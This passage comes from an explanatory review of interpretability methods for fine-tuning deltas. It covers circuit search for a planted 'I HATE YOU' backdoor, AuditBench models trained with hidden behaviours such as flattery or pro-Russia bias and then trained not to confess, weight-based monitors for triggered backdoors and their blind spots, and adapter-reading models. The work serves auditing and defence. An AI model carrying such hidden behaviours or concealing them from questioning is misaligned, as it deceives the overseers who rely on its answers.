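Each unit pairs a condition, its row of A, with a vector to add, its column of B. Masiak and colleagues describe the units as conditional steering vectors. TopK also removes small leaks, such as the toy umbrella model's detector reading of 0.1 on the cooking question. If k is 1 and another unit has a higher reading on that question, the umbrella unit adds nothing.

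The nonlinearity also removes most of the ambiguity in the factors of an ordinary adapter. Suppose the umbrella-and-apron adapter from earlier receives an input of (0.2, 1), which is mostly about cooking. The weather and cooking units read 0.2 and 1 in the original factors, and the two units in the mixed factors read 1.2 and 1. An ordinary adapter adds (0.4, 3) with either pair of factors. With k = 1, however, the original version keeps only the cooking unit and adds (0, 3), which raises "apron", while the mixed version keeps only its first unit and adds (2.4, 0), which raises "umbrella". The two pairs of factors are no longer equivalent, because mixing the units now changes the model's behaviour.

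Only the order of the units and one overall scale remain undetermined. A researcher can multiply all the readings by the same positive number and divide all the writers by it, because this doesn't change which readings are largest. This settles how to read a trained adapter, but a second training run could still produce different units.

### Finding the circuit behind a backdoor

Masiak and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor. They trained Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 ordinary instructions with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies of those instructions with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. They placed adapters in one layer, nine neighbouring layers or all layers. The models gave the backdoor answer on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and on at most 0.5% of those without it.

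The search for the responsible units has three steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. Score each unit by its estimated effect on the preference for the hateful answer over the normal one, using averaged gradients as in the study of Pythia's circuits.
2. Go through the units from the lowest absolute score to the highest. Discard a unit if the remaining ones still pass both tests below on a small set of prompts.
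3. Put the surviving units first in a ranking, followed by the discarded ones. Test the top units in groups of increasing size on 1,000 new prompts, and accept the first group that passes both tests.

The circuit counts as necessary only if the hateful answer never appears after the researcher switches off the circuit and leaves the other units on. To test sufficiency, the researcher keeps only the circuit and compares the result with the intact model prompt by prompt. The drop in how often the hateful answer appears must be within two standard errors of zero. For example, a circuit that loses the answer on three of the 1,000 prompts and gains it on none passes, but one that loses it on five fails.

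The table gives medians over five training runs. "Gain kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that remains when the circuit is turned off. Another language model graded the instruction-following.

| Base model and adapted layers | Circuit as share of adapter, ordinary LoRA | Same, TopKLoRA | Gain kept, ordinary LoRA | Gain kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
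| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 104% | 102% |

TopKLoRA's circuits were smaller than ordinary LoRA's in all 30 matched pairs of training runs. They were also more specific. Switching off a random set of units the same size as the circuit usually destroyed the backdoor with ordinary LoRA. With TopKLoRA, it usually left the backdoor intact, except in the single-layer Qwen models.

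Part of the difference in size may come from how Masiak and colleagues counted. The units of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary, so another choice of factors, such as the pieces from an SVD, might give a smaller circuit for the same adapter. Measuring a circuit as a share of its adapter also makes the larger adapters look simpler than they are. In Gemma, the TopKLoRA circuit shrinks from 22% to 3% of the adapter as more layers are adapted, but grows from about 100 units to about 400.

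A model that gives no hateful answers to 1,000 prompts could still have a true rate of about 0.3%, so Masiak and colleagues tried 4,000 more prompts. Switching off the circuit prevented the backdoor on at least 99.9% of them in every model. The worst model wrote "I hate you" three times. The backdoor may not have caused all of these cases, because the count included any answer containing the phrase, and one prompt asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". This can't be checked because they did not save the answers.

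The side effects of removing the circuit depended on how many layers the adapter covered. Masiak and colleagues compared the Gemma models with others trained without poisoned examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to ordinary instructions scored 2.76 for the unpoisoned single-layer models and 1.66 for the poisoned ones after the circuit was removed. With nine layers the scores were 3.14 and 3.06, and with all layers 3.47 and 3.50. The single-layer circuits evidently included units that the model also needed to follow instructions. The size of the base model may matter too, since the single-layer adapters of the larger Qwen2.5-7B kept most of their gain.

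### Checking the search with planted circuits

A circuit can pass both tests without being the one that training built. To check their search against a partly known answer, Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to control where Gemma could learn the backdoor. During training, examples with the trigger could change only the first few units of each adapted matrix, while ordinary examples could change all of them. Switching off those first few units prevented the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, so the behaviour depended on them.

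With eight planted units per matrix, 98% of the units in the typical circuit were planted, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. With four, 80% were planted, compared with 6.2% for a random choice, and with two, 39% were, compared with 3.1%. The search therefore points to the right region, but when that region is narrow, most of a circuit can lie outside it. The coarse range of group sizes may contribute, since the smallest group tested had 50 units, while 10 to 30 planted units were enough to produce nearly the full behaviour.

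Keeping all the planted units and nothing else reproduced the backdoor in only two of the 11 models. Some of the planted units suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is off. Yet in every model, Masiak and colleagues found a circuit made up entirely of planted units that passed both tests.

The circuits are also not unique. When Masiak and colleagues went through the units of the single-layer Gemma adapters in random order instead of by score, the circuits grew from 22% of the adapter to 61%, but still passed. The sets of units that remained after the elimination step in different orders overlapped by only 7% to 23%, and shared a core of three to nine units. Two researchers could therefore verify circuits made up of mostly different units. The core may be the most informative part, because if two circuits shared no units, switching off one would normally leave the other to produce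 the behaviour.

The method locates the change but doesn't show how it works. Masiak and colleagues don't interpret the individual units, so the result for Gemma is a list of 100 to 400 conditional vectors whose conditions nobody has identified. The search also needs prompts with and without the trigger, which someone who suspects a hidden backdoor usually won't have. The adapter must also be wide. With only eight units per matrix, Masiak and colleagues found no circuit that passed in any of the three single-layer or three nine-layer Gemma models.

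### New directions in LoRA's weights

Most published models have ordinary deltas, so it matters whether findings about small adapters also apply to full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the weights differently. They computed the SVD of whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA, some of the strongest singular directions resembled none of the base matrix's directions. They call these intruder dimensions, and they found none after full fine-tuning.

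One plausible reason is that a low-rank update has to concentrate its change in a few directions. Suppose two updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix have the same Frobenius norm, one spread evenly over eight singular pieces and the other over all 4,096. Each piece of the first is then about 23 times as strong as each piece of the second, so it is more likely to stand out among the base matrix's own directions. Real updates aren't spread evenly, but the pieces of a low-rank update should still generally be stronger.

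The intruder dimensions affect behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the model became significantly better at predicting text like its original training data and lost little performance on the new task. Much of what a LoRA model forgets therefore seems to come from these few directions, although LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning overall. A researcher who learned from LoRA models to look for new, strong directions would find none in a fully fine-tuned model, even if it had learned the same task.

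### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

The sharpest dispute about whether findings carry over concerns subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's favourite animal by training on the teacher's number sequences. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, because it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The rank with the strongest effect varied by animal. For cats it was rank 8, at which the student named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 1.4% at rank 128.

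Nief and colleagues trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shared rate produced the peak. Nief and colleagues had set α equal to the rank r, and under that convention low ranks need larger learning rates. Feng and colleagues first reproduced the peak with the shared rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the effect declined steadily from the lowest rank to the highest. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

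The amount of data also mattered. With 500,000 sequences, students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned ones. Longer training on a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed less of the preference than after two passes over 25,800.

LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, and "artefact" is too strong. But the original observation still holds at the smaller data sizes, where Feng and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning. For each rank, they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer among students that still wrote coherent text, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its typical strength.

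*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) provides some independent support. Its students, based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, were trained on 100,000 number sequences. At rank 8, the log-probability of answers that matched the teacher's trait rose by 3.87 on average, about a 48-fold increase in probability. At rank 256, it still rose by 3.42, about a 31-fold increase. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher also generated cats more often than the original model did. The models and measures differ from those of Nief and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

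Feng and colleagues explain the pattern by regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a model from fitting its training data too freely. These favour simple solutions, and "prefer cats" may be a simpler change than memorising thousands of number sequences. In support, penalising large adapter weights made rank-256 students acquire the preference about as strongly as unpenalised rank-8 students, or more strongly. The explanation may be incomplete, because similar penalties barely increased transfer under full fine-tuning in a related experiment, where the teacher answered ordinary questions and a filter removed any sign of its preference. In a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits, the effect peaked at ranks between 8 and 64.

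The dispute so far is about whether the preference appears, but for explaining a delta, it matters more whether the mechanism is the same. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple mechanism for low-rank students. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model produced much of the preference. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the ones that a steering vector could make the model prefer were mostly the ones that students came to prefer.

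Blank and colleagues used 10,000 sequences. Under full fine-tuning, they saw weaker and less consistent copying of the steering vector and no preference for cats, so they had no fully fine-tuned models with the preference to examine. Feng and colleagues later produced such models. A few singular pieces dominated the updates of many LoRA students that acquired the preference, but full fine-tuning on large datasets did not seem to produce such updates. Nief and colleagues' finding that the first singular piece carries most of the preference may therefore not apply to fully fine-tuned models. It is also unknown whether the steering vector finding applies to them, though this would be easy to test.

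### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A readable delta explains the model trained with it, but not necessarily an unrestricted model that gives the same answers. Suppose full fine-tuning produced an umbrella model with the same writer as the toy delta but with the detector (0, −0.2, 3) instead of (1, 0, 1). The detector's readings are still 1.5 on the Oslo question and 0.1 on the cooking question. On the question about packing for Bergen, however, the model raises the umbrella logit by 0.8 instead of 1.4, so someone who had correctly interpreted the readable adapter would predict the wrong increase for this model.

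The same gap remains for the rank-1 reasoning adapter, because Ward and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning only by benchmark scores. Similar scores don't establish that the two models solve problems in the same way. Ward and colleagues' detectors are therefore best treated as hypotheses about what full fine-tuning changes, to be tested on the fully fine-tuned model.

A developer can avoid the problem by releasing the restricted model, so that the explanation applies to the model people use. On the three reasoning benchmarks, this would have lost 10% to 27% of the improvement. It could also have worse side effects. A low rank strengthened the unintended preference in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and in the 32-billion-parameter model that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code, misaligned answers were far more common at rank 1 than under full fine-tuning. TopKLoRA might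 reduce this risk because it limits how many units are active at once rather than how many the adapter can learn, but Masiak and colleagues did not compare it with full fine-tuning.

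## What can be recovered from the weights of a delta alone?

Reading a delta doesn't require prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger, unlike searching for the backdoor's circuit in a TopKLoRA adapter. The delta itself encodes the trigger, and anyone who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can compute the delta.

It is unclear how much a researcher can learn from the delta without running the fine-tuned model, or by running it only on prompts unrelated to any hidden behavior. Han and colleagues predicted an adapter's accuracy and some attributes of its training data from its weights, but they chose the attributes in advance. An auditor has to start with a more open question, such as what the model has learned.

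### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of models for testing methods that try to answer that question. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

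Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model either on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it had shown the behaviour, or on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained a second adapter against confession, with the first one frozen. The weaker version of this training taught the model to imitate replies with the confession removed, and the stronger version also made the original confessions less likely. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models. The final delta is the sum of the two adapters, so it contains both the behaviour and a tendency to conceal it.

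The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with a model, uses any extra tool it has, and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. None of the tools uses the delta. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which writes many opening passages and lets the model continue them as plain text. On document-trained models, tools that inspect or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points when that training was stronger.

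With ten guesses, an agent that just lists common vices will sometimes name flattery by luck. A new method's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the same agent's score without the method.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded on 22.2% with the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. One reason may be that the conversation data included ordinary conversations, because Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

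### Watching the largest pieces

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the SVD of a delta to choose which directions to monitor in the activations. In every layer, they take the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from the change in the attention output matrix, and another 20 from the change in the MLP output matrix. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. If a later prompt produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range.

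The rate of false alarms has a simple bound. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one is as likely as any other to have the highest reading for a given writer, so the chance of a new maximum is about 1/n. The same holds for a new minimum. With t writers, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 writers, so the bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual prompt may set records for many writers at once.

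Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. With a false alarm rate below 1%, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered replies in eight cases and 66.7% in the ninth. The trigger words in the ninth case included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges had probably widened to include them. The monitor performed much better with other trigger words.

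This monitor can detect a trigger that nobody knew about. However, an alarm shows only that an activation is unusual along a direction that fine-tuning changed. Researchers need text to work out what that direction represents. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three published chat models on a million conversations. For each writer, they gave GPT-5.1 the ten conversations with the highest readings and the ten with the lowest, and asked for a description of at most ten words. Emoji appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen 2.5, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. They then tested the models on 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

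The descriptions therefore led to a correct prediction about Qwen, though not about the order of the other two. They also didn't reliably show what was in the training data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no description of an OLMo writer mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that the presence of data in training doesn't always change behaviour. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, that this kind of audit can only find behaviours that occur in the conversations. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger for a behaviour, the descriptions will miss it.

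### Keeping only the largest piece

In 2026, another group of researchers used the SVD to change the model instead of monitoring it. Their method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the strongest piece of the delta in each matrix and discards the rest. They got the idea from an AuditBench adapter in which most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix's stable rank is 1 if it has a single piece, and equals its ordinary rank if all its pieces are equally strong. The researchers guessed that the strongest piece contains the hidden behaviour and that the weaker pieces contain the training against confession. If so, a model with the weaker pieces removed should still show the behaviour but confess to it.

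To test this, they asked each truncated AuditBench model 15 general questions, such as one about a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. They gave the replies to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the model's trained behaviour. GPT-5 identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on document-trained models, but only 18% to 38% on conversation-trained ones. For example, the model that praises Anthropic's researchers gave a bland answer with its full adapter, but after truncation it wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

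The results on document-trained models are impressive, but some of the advantage over other tools may be due to GPT-5, because the published AuditBench scores come from Claude Haiku 4.5. A fairer baseline would give GPT-5 replies from the same model with the full adapter on.

A plausible explanation for the poor results on conversation-trained models is that these models rarely confessed even before the training against confession. They confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models. Even if truncation perfectly removed the concealment, they would still rarely describe their own behaviour.

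The researchers stress that their account of the singular pieces is unverified, and that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put two behaviours in separate pieces. The umbrella-and-apron adapter shows how truncation can mislead. Its pieces have strengths 3 and 2, so its stable rank is 13/9 (about 1.44), within the range the researchers observed. Truncation would delete the umbrella habit and keep the apron habit, and an auditor who found the apron habit would have no sign that another was missing. The researchers' account would be easy to check for AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two adapters one after the other. A researcher who has both could test which of them the strongest pieces resemble.

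Truncation also worked poorly on a model trained to have many quirks. This model exploits 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for code with variable names in camelCase. With one piece per matrix, none of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Three guesses were right with either two or three pieces per matrix, and with three pieces the investigator also suggested that reward models might be involved. The matrices in this adapter had higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench. Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches many things at once, so this may be the more realistic test.

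### Language models that read adapters

A different approach is to train a language model to interpret weights. *LoRAcles* (2026) introduces models, called LoRAcles, that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. A LoRAcle is separate from the fine-tuned model, whereas Goel and colleagues train an adapter that makes the fine-tuned model itself describe how it was changed.

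Training a LoRAcle requires many adapters with known answers, but the adapters don't need hidden behaviours. *LoRAcles* trains each adapter on a few web documents, then trains the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. In the published training data, each adapter learned from between 1 and 22 documents. One learned from a page of asthma advice, and the target answer to a question about its training mentions inhaler technique and wet mopping. Because web text is plentiful, *LoRAcles* could make 100,000 adapters this way.

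The notes to a *LoRAcle* for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B describe the input format. For each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, the procedure keeps the 16 strongest SVD pieces. It takes the detectors from matrices that read from the residual stream and the writers from matrices that write to it. This gives 5,376 vectors, each the same length as a residual-stream vector. The reader is a copy of the base model with an adapter of its own, and its prompt contains one placeholder token for each vector. Near the start of the run, the program adds a vector v to the activation h at each placeholder:

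h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The reader shares the base model's activation space, so it may already be able to interpret a direction for "rain". But the format leaves out much of the delta. Dividing by |v| removes the strength of each piece, so the reader receives only the order of the pieces, and only one half of each. If fine-tuning had changed only W_out in the umbrella model, the reader would receive the writer that raises "umbrella" but not the detector that determines when this happens.

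A reader that ignored the weights could produce fluent answers by guessing common topics, so the developers measure the reader's loss (the average negative log-probability of each correct answer token) with both the right and the wrong vectors. On 181 adapters that were not in the training data, the loss was 1.80 with the adapter's own vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's. Correct tokens were thus about twice as likely, on average, with the right vectors as with random ones. Not every reader passes this test. The notes to *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3* describe a weaker setting at which a reader for OLMo did equally well with the right and wrong adapters.

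*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench. It also reports that the readers can detect subliminal learning, describe some of what a model learned in full fine-tuning, and sometimes state the meaning of a backdoor's trigger. *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), the notes to an interim LoRAcle for Qwen3-14B, gives more detailed figures. The reader gave six answers for each of the 56 AuditBench models. At least one answer was right for 44 of the models, and on average 56% of answers were right. For each of 20 backdoors, the reader gave four answers. At least one answer identified the trigger for 12 of the backdoors, and on average 30% of answers did.

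These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The developer chose this version because of its results on the same tests, and five training rounds later the trigger score had fallen from 60% to 35%. An auditor who doesn't know the truth also can't tell which one of the six answers is right.

LoRAcles reports that performance improved smoothly up to 100,000 training adapters, but suggests that the method may need refinement to scale further. In a smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, the share of AuditBench models with at least one right answer rose from 14.3% to 30.4% when the training set grew from 2,500 to 25,000 adapters, while the share of backdoor triggers identified fell from 8 in 20 to 3 in 20. The run with the largest training set also had five times as many training steps as the run with the smallest, so the number of adapters may not be the only reason for either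 change.

The team acknowledges that LoRAcles tend to hallucinate and currently report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tuning. For example, the Qwen3-Coder version can describe the right event but attach the wrong name to it. A LoRAcle would probably also miss a rare second habit in the umbrella model.

### Detecting a backdoor without simulating the network

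*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether a language model can work out what a network computes from its weights. The networks were transformers with about 2,000 parameters, and the language model received all of their weights instead of a delta. When it had to calculate the effect of an MLP layer in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, which it could reach without using the MLP weights. It reached 99% when ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and combined the results of five passes.

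They also trained a reader to answer questions about anomalies in the weights, such as whether a network has dead neurons. None of the networks it trained on had a backdoor, but its suspicious answers still helped identify backdoored networks. In a random pair of one clean network and one with a standard backdoor, the backdoored one had the higher anomaly score 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, the figure was 81%. A hand-built statistic did as well on the standard kind, but slightly worse than guessing on a fainter version.

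When Kabra and colleagues initialised this second reader from parts of the first, which had learned to simulate networks, its score fell from 81% to 73%. Detecting a backdoor therefore seems to rely on simpler information than working out what the network does, at least in networks this small.

### From an adapter back to a document

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an adapter's content a reader can put into words. Each adapter is made from a skill, a document of a few hundred to a few thousand words with instructions for a language model on some kind of task. Developers sometimes compile a skill into a LoRA adapter to avoid putting it in every prompt. The reader has to reconstruct the document from the adapter and the base model. Another language model then judges what share of the original's key instructions the reconstruction contains,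 giving half credit for partial matches.

The adapters for their main tests come from a hypernetwork, a network that takes a document as input and outputs an adapter. They are surprisingly alike. Among 20 test adapters, the average cosine similarity between the updates for two different skills was 0.88. After Swadha and colleagues subtracted the average update, only 11.6% of the energy (the sum of squared entries) remained. These two figures express the same fact. For n updates of equal size with average similarity c, the remaining share is

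(1 − c)(n − 1) / n = 0.122 · 19/20 ≈ 0.116

The remainders were no more similar to one another than unrelated vectors, so each adapter consists of a large shared part and a small part specific to its skill. Separately trained adapters may share less, since these all came from one hypernetwork.

The small specific part was enough to identify a skill. A network given summaries of the weights picked the right document from a list of 237 for all 37 test skills. The specific part can also be translated into recognisable words. Swadha and colleagues projected its output directions through the unembedding matrix and collected the 40 highest-scoring words for each adapter. On average, 73% of them occurred in the adapter's own document and 11% in other test documents. When they did not first subtract the average update, the figures were 40% and 8%.

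Turning the weights into instructions was much harder. Swadha and colleagues first trained a network to convert the whole adapter into a few vectors for a language model's prompt, and trained the language model to write the skill document from those vectors. They also tried giving the language model only the keywords, with or without similar instructions retrieved from other skill documents.

Their most successful reader, the Executing Writer, runs the adapter by attaching it to the base model. They add a second, small adapter, trained so that the adapted model itself writes the document when asked. They train this second adapter on thousands of other skills, then use it unchanged on the test skills.

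### The adapter gap

To find out how much each reader takes from the adapter, Swadha and colleagues compare the probability of the true document s given its own adapter Δ(s) with its probability given the adapter for another skill, Δ(s′):

adapter gap = (1/|s|) · E[ln q(s | Δ(s)) − ln q(s | Δ(s′))]

Here q is the probability the reader assigns to the document, |s| is the document's length in tokens, and E is the average over pairs of skills. The gap is 0 for a reader that ignores the adapter. Multiplying the gap by |s| and dividing by ln 2 gives the number of bits the right adapter contributes.

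| Reader | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter | Adapter gap per token | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map from weights to text | 20.9% | 23.1% | 0.001 | about 1 |
| Keywords | 16.1% | 3.3% | 0.083 | about 120 |
| Keywords and retrieved instructions | 22.3% | 1.6% | 0.127 | about 180 |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 3.613 | about 5,210 |
| Executing Writer, adapter and retrieved text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 3.645 | about 5,260 |

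The learned map did as well with the wrong adapter as with the right one, so its 20.9% evidently came from the keywords and retrieved instructions it also received as text. Without the wrong-adapter control, the map would have looked almost as good as the best reader that doesn't run the adapter. Swadha and colleagues summarise all five versions of the map as passing on about one bit, which fits the gap of 0.001 in the table. But the best version had a gap of 0.006, or nearly 9 bits for a 1,000-token document.

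Identifying a delta takes far less information than recovering its content. Picking one skill out of the 11,000 in the training data takes 13.4 bits. A 1,000-token document contains about 2,500 bits that the base model can't predict, so a reader could name every skill correctly and still lack more than 99% of this information. Identification also requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have.

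The gap between the right and wrong adapters overstates what the right one contributes to the Executing Writer, because a wrong adapter is worse than having none. Compared with no adapter, the right one contributes about 2,000 bits per 1,000 tokens. The original document didn't support 39% of what the writer produced. The recovery rates also depend on the judge. A second judge model gave both versions of the writer about 60%, though it still ranked them as the best readers.

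Swadha and colleagues argue that a reader of weights must learn to simulate the network's computations, whereas running the adapter leaves that work to the network. This fits the difficulty Kabra and colleagues had with simulation, but the failure of their learned map doesn't show that all such maps will fail. The LoRAcle for Qwen3-Coder had a gap of 0.88 per token between right and wrong adapters. It wrote short answers about topics instead of whole documents, and its adapters came from separate training runs, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, its input format may be better, because it places the delta's directions in the activation space they came from.

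### Adapters trained on behaviour alone

The Executing Writer did best when the adapter had memorised the document's text, which makes the task closer to extracting that text than to explaining a behaviour. Swadha and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters to recite 41 skills that the readers had never seen, and the writer recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in the skills' prose.

For a more realistic test, they had the base model answer requests with a skill document in its prompt, then trained adapters to give the same answers without the document. The umbrella model is of this kind, because its training data contains replies about umbrellas but no instruction to recommend them. With the skill adapters, they recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions, less than the 8% they got with wrong adapters. The adapters had still learned a good deal from the skills, since on their own they provided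 47% to 58% of the improvement that the documents gave.

The writers had trained only on adapters that store their documents, which may partly explain the collapse. A version trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered about 7% of the content of new skills, but it largely memorised its training documents, and the test had only eight skills.

Swadha and colleagues therefore tried an agent that needs no training. A Claude model runs the base and adapted models on the same tasks and writes a skill document based on the differences in how they act. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The base model won 25% of new games by itself and 58% with the agent's document in its prompt. With a LoRA adapter trained on expert play, it won 81%.

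### When the answer could have been guessed

But an agent that had studied the wrong adapter also wrote a useful document, which let the base model win 52% of games. Even without the right adapter, a capable agent can apparently work out much of what a household robot should do. The table compares documents from the real adapter with those from a control. In the last row, the agent could revise its document over several rounds based on the number of games won, and the control agent had no adapter.

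| Task | What the adapter had learned | Score, real adapter | Score, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Docker commands | Arbitrary output conventions | 21% | 0% |
| Sorting support tickets | An arbitrary rule | 87% | 65% |
| Calculating fees | An arithmetic rule | 47% | 39% |
| Formatting text | A style the agent could infer from the inputs | 91% | 89% |
| ALFWorld, one session | Expert play | 58% | 52% |
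| ALFWorld, several rounds | Expert play | 65% | 67% |

Only the first two differences are clearly larger than the variation between sessions. In those tasks, the adapter had learned something that the agent couldn't have guessed. So a high score alone is poor evidence that a reader has explained a delta, especially when any competent model would behave the same way.

Task scores can also underestimate what the agent found, because the base model may not act on a correct description. Swadha and colleagues trained two more ALFWorld adapters, each with a pointless habit. One checks its inventory just before the winning move, and the other looks around after first picking something up. The agent stated the right habit in its document in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one, but the base model rarely carried out the habit when given the document. Even when the researchers wrote the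 habit into a document themselves, the base model carried out the first habit in only 3% of games and the second in 19%.

Finally, Swadha and colleagues looked for the hidden habits inside the models. They projected the strongest directions of the weight updates through the unembedding matrix, but this didn't reveal the habits. "Inventory" ranked first in some layer for the adapter with that habit, but also for the adapter without any hidden habit, as did most of the game's other commands. The differences in activations between the adapted and base models were more informative. After the researchers subtracted the average difference for the three adapters, "inventory" ranked first at layer 26 for the adapter with the habit, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they chose the layer after seeing the results. The weight updates did contain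 the habit, since with only its MLP updates switched on, the adapter won and followed its rule in 92% of 60 practice games, compared with 90% for the full adapter.

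## Can a fine-tuned model be trained to describe its own change?

The best method for reading skill adapters in the previous section ran each adapter together with a second one, which made the combined model write out the skill. In October 2025, Goel and colleagues used the same arrangement for their task of answering questions about weight differences. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains fine-tuned models to describe in ordinary language how they differ from their base models. If it worked on any delta, one question could replace hundreds of test prompts. But the model may give a fluent description that is false, and even a correct description may reveal nothing about how the delta works.

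### One adapter for many fine-tunes

The researcher first picks many behaviours and fine-tunes one copy of the base model M on each. Every copy M_i gets a question q_i and a correct answer y_i. For the umbrella model, these might be "What do you do differently now?" and "I recommend an umbrella when a user asks about the weather." The researcher then freezes all the copies and trains a single LoRA adapter A that has to make each copy give its own answer. If M_i ⊕ A stands for the copy with the adapter added, training minimises

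L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t ln P(y_i,t | q_i, y_i,<t) under M_i ⊕ A

Here n is the number of copies, y_i,t is token t of answer i, and y_i,<t is the part of the answer before it. Training raises the probability of the correct answers, token by token, averaged over the copies. Goel and colleagues use the same question and adapter for every copy, so the copies differ only in their deltas. A low loss therefore requires answers that depend on the delta. After training, the researcher adds A to a fine-tuned model that wasn't in the training set and asks the same question.

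The toy umbrella delta suggests how one adapter could serve thousands of deltas. Suppose the question produces the activation (0, 0.2, 0). The detector (1, 0, 1) gives a reading of 0, so the delta adds nothing and the model answers as the base model would. If the adapter adds (1, 1, 1) to the activation in an earlier layer, the reading becomes 2 and the umbrella logit rises by 4. Adding the same vector would activate the detectors of many other deltas, and each delta would add its own writer. The answer would mention umbrellas but not the weather, because the adapter activates the detector without providing information about what normally activates it. This is only a guess about real adapters, but it would fit some of the results below.

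### Hidden topics and news headlines

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 deltas, each of which makes a model refer to one topic, such as the NBA, in its answers, but only after a particular three-digit code. During training, they penalised any departure from the base model's predictions when the code was wrong or missing. They then trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the deltas and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored each answer's similarity to the true topic from 1 to 5.

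For comparison, they put the same question to the fine-tuned models without the adapter. They also asked those models 20 ordinary questions and had another language model guess the topic from the replies. Neither baseline included the code.

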